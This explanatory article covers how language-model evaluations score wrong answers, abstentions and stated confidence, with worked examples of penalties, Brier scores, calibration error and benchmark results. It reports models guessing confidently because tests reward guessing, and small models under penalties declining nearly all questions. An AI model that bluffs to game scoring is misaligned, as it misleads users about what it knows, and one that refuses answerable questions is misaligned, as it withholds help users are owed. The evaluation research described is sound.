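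For the first premise, Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four prominent leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, but 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations. Practice has shifted a little since this mid-2025 survey. For example, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index now gives some weight to the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience.

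The third premise has the least direct evidence. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. A model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The published scores imply that this cut the wrong answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 28% to 9% of questions, but also lowered its accuracy from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but not how often developers act on it. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though its many abstentions left it slightly less accurate than o4-mini.

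This argument explains why models still guess after the later stages of training. Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers prove that the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage, even if the data contain no errors.

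### Setting a price for mistakes

The proposed remedy is to charge for wrong answers and tell the model the price. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. With a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

p − L(1 − p)

which is above zero when p > L / (1 + L). If an evaluator wants the model to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold t, the penalty must therefore be

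L = t / (1 − t)

This gives a penalty of 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The 2025 version prints 2 for 0.75, which would set the threshold at two-thirds.) The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.85, with a gain of 0.15 points for a right answer and a loss of 0.85 for a wrong one, equivalent to a penalty of about 5.7.

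A score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, like the net score on AA-Omniscience, has a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Anyone who ranks models by it assumes that an answer is worth giving whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

The choice of penalty can decide which model ranks first. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of questions and wrong on 22%, and Gemini 4 Carbon was right on 59% and wrong on 5%. Their scores per hundred questions are:

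| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 57 | 56.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2 | 44 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −130 | 14 |

Fable scores higher only when 68 − 22L > 59 − 5L, which means the penalty for a wrong answer, L, must be less than 9/17 (about 0.53) of the credit for a right one. At a penalty of 9, Fable scores −130, whereas a model that never answered would score zero.

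This comparison is a little unfair to Fable, which might have abstained more if it had been told that a mistake would lose nine points. Kalai and colleagues therefore want evaluators to put the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an "open rubric", in mainstream tests as well as specialized hallucination tests. They point out that students also guess more in exams than in ordinary life, because they know how exams are marked.

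Stating the rule for when to answer can change a ranking even when wrong answers carry no penalty. In a new run of SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini under the usual prompt (16.0% against 20.6%). When the prompt told both models always to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate (21.8% against 20.2%). Under the usual prompt it had declined 63% of the questions, so its score understated how many it could answer correctly.

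### Three measures of confidence

A penalty tests only the decision to answer. If a model also states its confidence as a number, evaluators can test that number too. Suppose a model answers ten questions, stating 90% confidence in five answers, four of which are right, and 60% confidence in the other five, two of which are right.

The **Brier score** is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

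Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the stated confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each right answer at 90% adds 0.01 and the wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, each right answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one 0.36. The total is 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225. Lower is better.

The Brier score rewards accurate reporting. If the true chance of being right is q and the model states p, the expected score is

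(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p = q. A model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating its confidence or by hedging everything.

**Expected calibration error** groups answers by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. In the example, the gap is 10 points for the 90% group (80% were right) and 20 points for the 60% group (40% were right). The two groups are the same size, so the error is the average of the two gaps, 0.15. The result depends on how the evaluator draws the groups. Suppose answers stated at 61% are right 71% of the time, and an equal number stated at 69% are right 59% of the time. An evaluator who put them all in one group would find an average confidence of 65%, an accuracy of 65% and no error.

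The **risk–coverage curve** shows how a model's error rate changes as it answers fewer questions, keeping those on which it is most confident. Coverage is the share of questions answered, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The model in the example has a risk of 40% at full coverage. If it gave only the answers at 90% confidence, its coverage would be 50% and its risk 20%. An ordinary test measures only one point on this curve, the risk at the coverage that results from the model's own abstentions. Two models with different abstention rates are easier to compare by their risks at the same coverage.

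### Calibrated but ignorant

A weather forecaster in a town where it rains on 30% of days could announce a 30% chance of rain every morning. The forecasts would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A language model's stated confidence can likewise be calibrated but uninformative. The table compares the model in the example with one that is also right on 60% of questions but always states 60% confidence.

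| | Model that varies its confidence | Model that always states 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.15 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.24 |
| Risk at 50% coverage | 20% | 40% |

The first model is worse calibrated but more useful, because its confidence helps a reader decide which answers to check. The Brier score reflects this advantage, but the calibration error doesn't. The risk–coverage curve also reflects it but doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on how the answers are ranked by confidence. If the first model had stated 99% and 98% instead of 90% and 60%, its curve would be the same, but a reader who took the numbers literally would be badly misled.

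Kalai and colleagues give two extreme cases to explain why calibration error can't serve as a hallucination rate. A model that always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero if it is always wrong, and the worst possible calibration error if it is always right. OpenAI adds that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate, so a small model that knows little could still be well calibrated.

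### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. A quarter of the questions were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Somebody who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

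Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103. Five of the 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, did worse than the guesser, so they would have scored better by picking options at random and reporting confidence no higher than chance. The paper also concludes that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but the difference in scores is too small to show at three decimal places. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105 with an accuracy of only 70.5%, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so the volunteer evidently had a good idea of which answers were guesses.

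Other tests found overconfidence in strong models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more. Its confidence in these answers averaged 98.5%, which implies about two errors, but it made 21, for an accuracy of 82.9%.

A model's average calibration error can hide how well calibrated it is at its highest confidence level, where people are least likely to check its answers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports overall calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2, 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 on filling gaps in proofs. At the highest confidence level, the errors were 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude and 0.12 for Gemini. A mathematician could reasonably act on GPT-5.2's highest confidence rating in that task, though there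 is no reason to prefer it to Gemini based on overall error alone.

Calibration also varies with the test. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports calibration errors between 0.47 and 0.85 for ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Most of these models were smaller or cheaper than the three in the proof study, so the difficulty of the questions may explain only part of the difference.

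### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A model might state its confidence accurately but not use it when deciding whether to answer. Wang and colleagues tested this by telling the ten models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least 99%. The models answered almost every question, whatever the penalty. Instructing them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

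The researchers then made the decisions themselves by discarding every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. For penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, this raised GPT-5-mini's rescaled score from −0.54 to −0.09, so the stated confidence contained useful information that the model hadn't used. But none of the ten models reached zero even after this filtering, so a user would still have been better off without their answers.

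The larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, abstained more as the threshold rose, in all cases but one. Stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models still abstained too little at penalties of 3 and 9, where all four scored below zero without the consistency check. Their successors may do better.

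More abstention doesn't prove that a model is following the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points, when it should have increased it. Abstention had little room to rise from such a high level, but it rose by at most 3.4 points in four other models that abstained on 38–66% of questions.

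One line in a prompt could therefore cut these models' overall error rates to 9% or less without improving their judgement of what they know. In Messick's terms, the wording would be a source of construct-irrelevant variance. Training didn't reliably solve the problem either. Moon trained one model to abstain according to the threshold, and at a threshold of 0.75 it answered only 1% of questions. When the prompt also asked it to reply in a few words, it answered more than 93%.

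The wording of the threshold also affects how often a model abstains. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time at thresholds below 80% under the first prompt. The researchers wrote 20 paraphrases with the help of another model and chose one that worked better. An evaluator who tried only the first prompt would have underestimated what Gemma could do, but a user who asks an ordinary question may never see the behaviour that the chosen prompt produces.

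### Whether people heed a hedge

An expression of uncertainty protects users only if it changes what they do. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people could accept or reject an AI partner's contributions to a shared task. When the researchers added hedges to exactly the 36 wrong contributions, acceptance of those fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the right ones hardly changed.

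People heeded the hedges but still accepted a third of the errors that carried one. In the earlier example of a pharmacist with two models, the cautious model was safer only if she accepted no more than 15% of its flagged errors. At 34%, it would mislead her 106 times in 1,000 answers, compared with 50 for the model that never flagged its answers. A pharmacist whose job is to check answers would probably do better than the people in this study, but a patient in a hurry might not.

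No real system can identify exactly which of its statements are wrong. When the researchers placed hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, 29 of the 42 flagged contributions were wrong and 13 were right. Acceptance of the flagged errors fell from 57% to 41%, though this drop could be due to chance. Acceptance of the 13 right ones fell from 87% to 49%. Given the 29 wrong and 13 right contributions, the hedges led people to reject about one right contribution for every error they avoided. Acceptance of the errors without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. If that rise is real, people may have taken the absence of a hedge as a sign that the AI was right.

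A measure of calibration would favour a model with better-placed hedges, but it can't show how readers respond to them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that withholding a doubtful answer may be better than giving it with low confidence if readers ignore warnings.

### Objections to rewarding abstention

Moon's results show that penalties can make models too cautious to be useful. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 0.5, the small models declined 93% of questions. Yet when Moon set the threshold outside the models, using the models' own judgements of whether their answers were right, they could answer 46% of the same questions with 71% accuracy.

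GPT-5-mini's abstentions on SimpleQA look much better chosen. When told always to guess, it answered about 62 more questions per hundred but got only about six more right. If its other answers stayed the same, it had less than a one in ten chance of being right on the questions it had declined. An evaluator can check for excessive caution in the same way by testing a model both with a penalty and with an instruction to guess. Publishing coverage next to risk would also show whether a model kept its error rate low by answering almost no questions.

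The right threshold also differs between uses. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with a wrong capacity limit for a lift. They want evaluators to test several thresholds rather than one, but they concede that users rarely state a threshold in their questions. A model that follows thresholds perfectly in a test would still have to estimate how much a mistake would harm the person asking.

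A company that knows its users could set the threshold itself and discard answers with confidence below it, as Moon did, but it would need labelled examples from the same kind of work. When Moon adjusted the models' confidence using TriviaQA and then applied a threshold of 0.75 to PopQA, another set of factual questions, the result was worse than never answering. The same confidence corresponded to a different accuracy on the new questions, so a hospital couldn't safely use a threshold tested on trivia.

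Long answers are harder still, because the evaluator must also choose whether to apply the threshold to each claim or to the whole answer. If a report makes 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, a 90% threshold allows all 20 when applied to each claim, but only two when applied to the whole report.

Evaluators would also need a confidence figure for each claim, which ordinary prose seldom includes. A writer may say "probably", leave out a doubtful detail or give a season instead of a date. In the 2025 paper, OpenAI suggests avoiding the need for a confidence figure by comparing a model's right and wrong answers across several stated thresholds. This works for a birthday, where "in autumn" is a safer answer than "30 September". For a 20-claim report, the evaluator would still have to decide how much credit to give a vaguer version with fewer mistakes.
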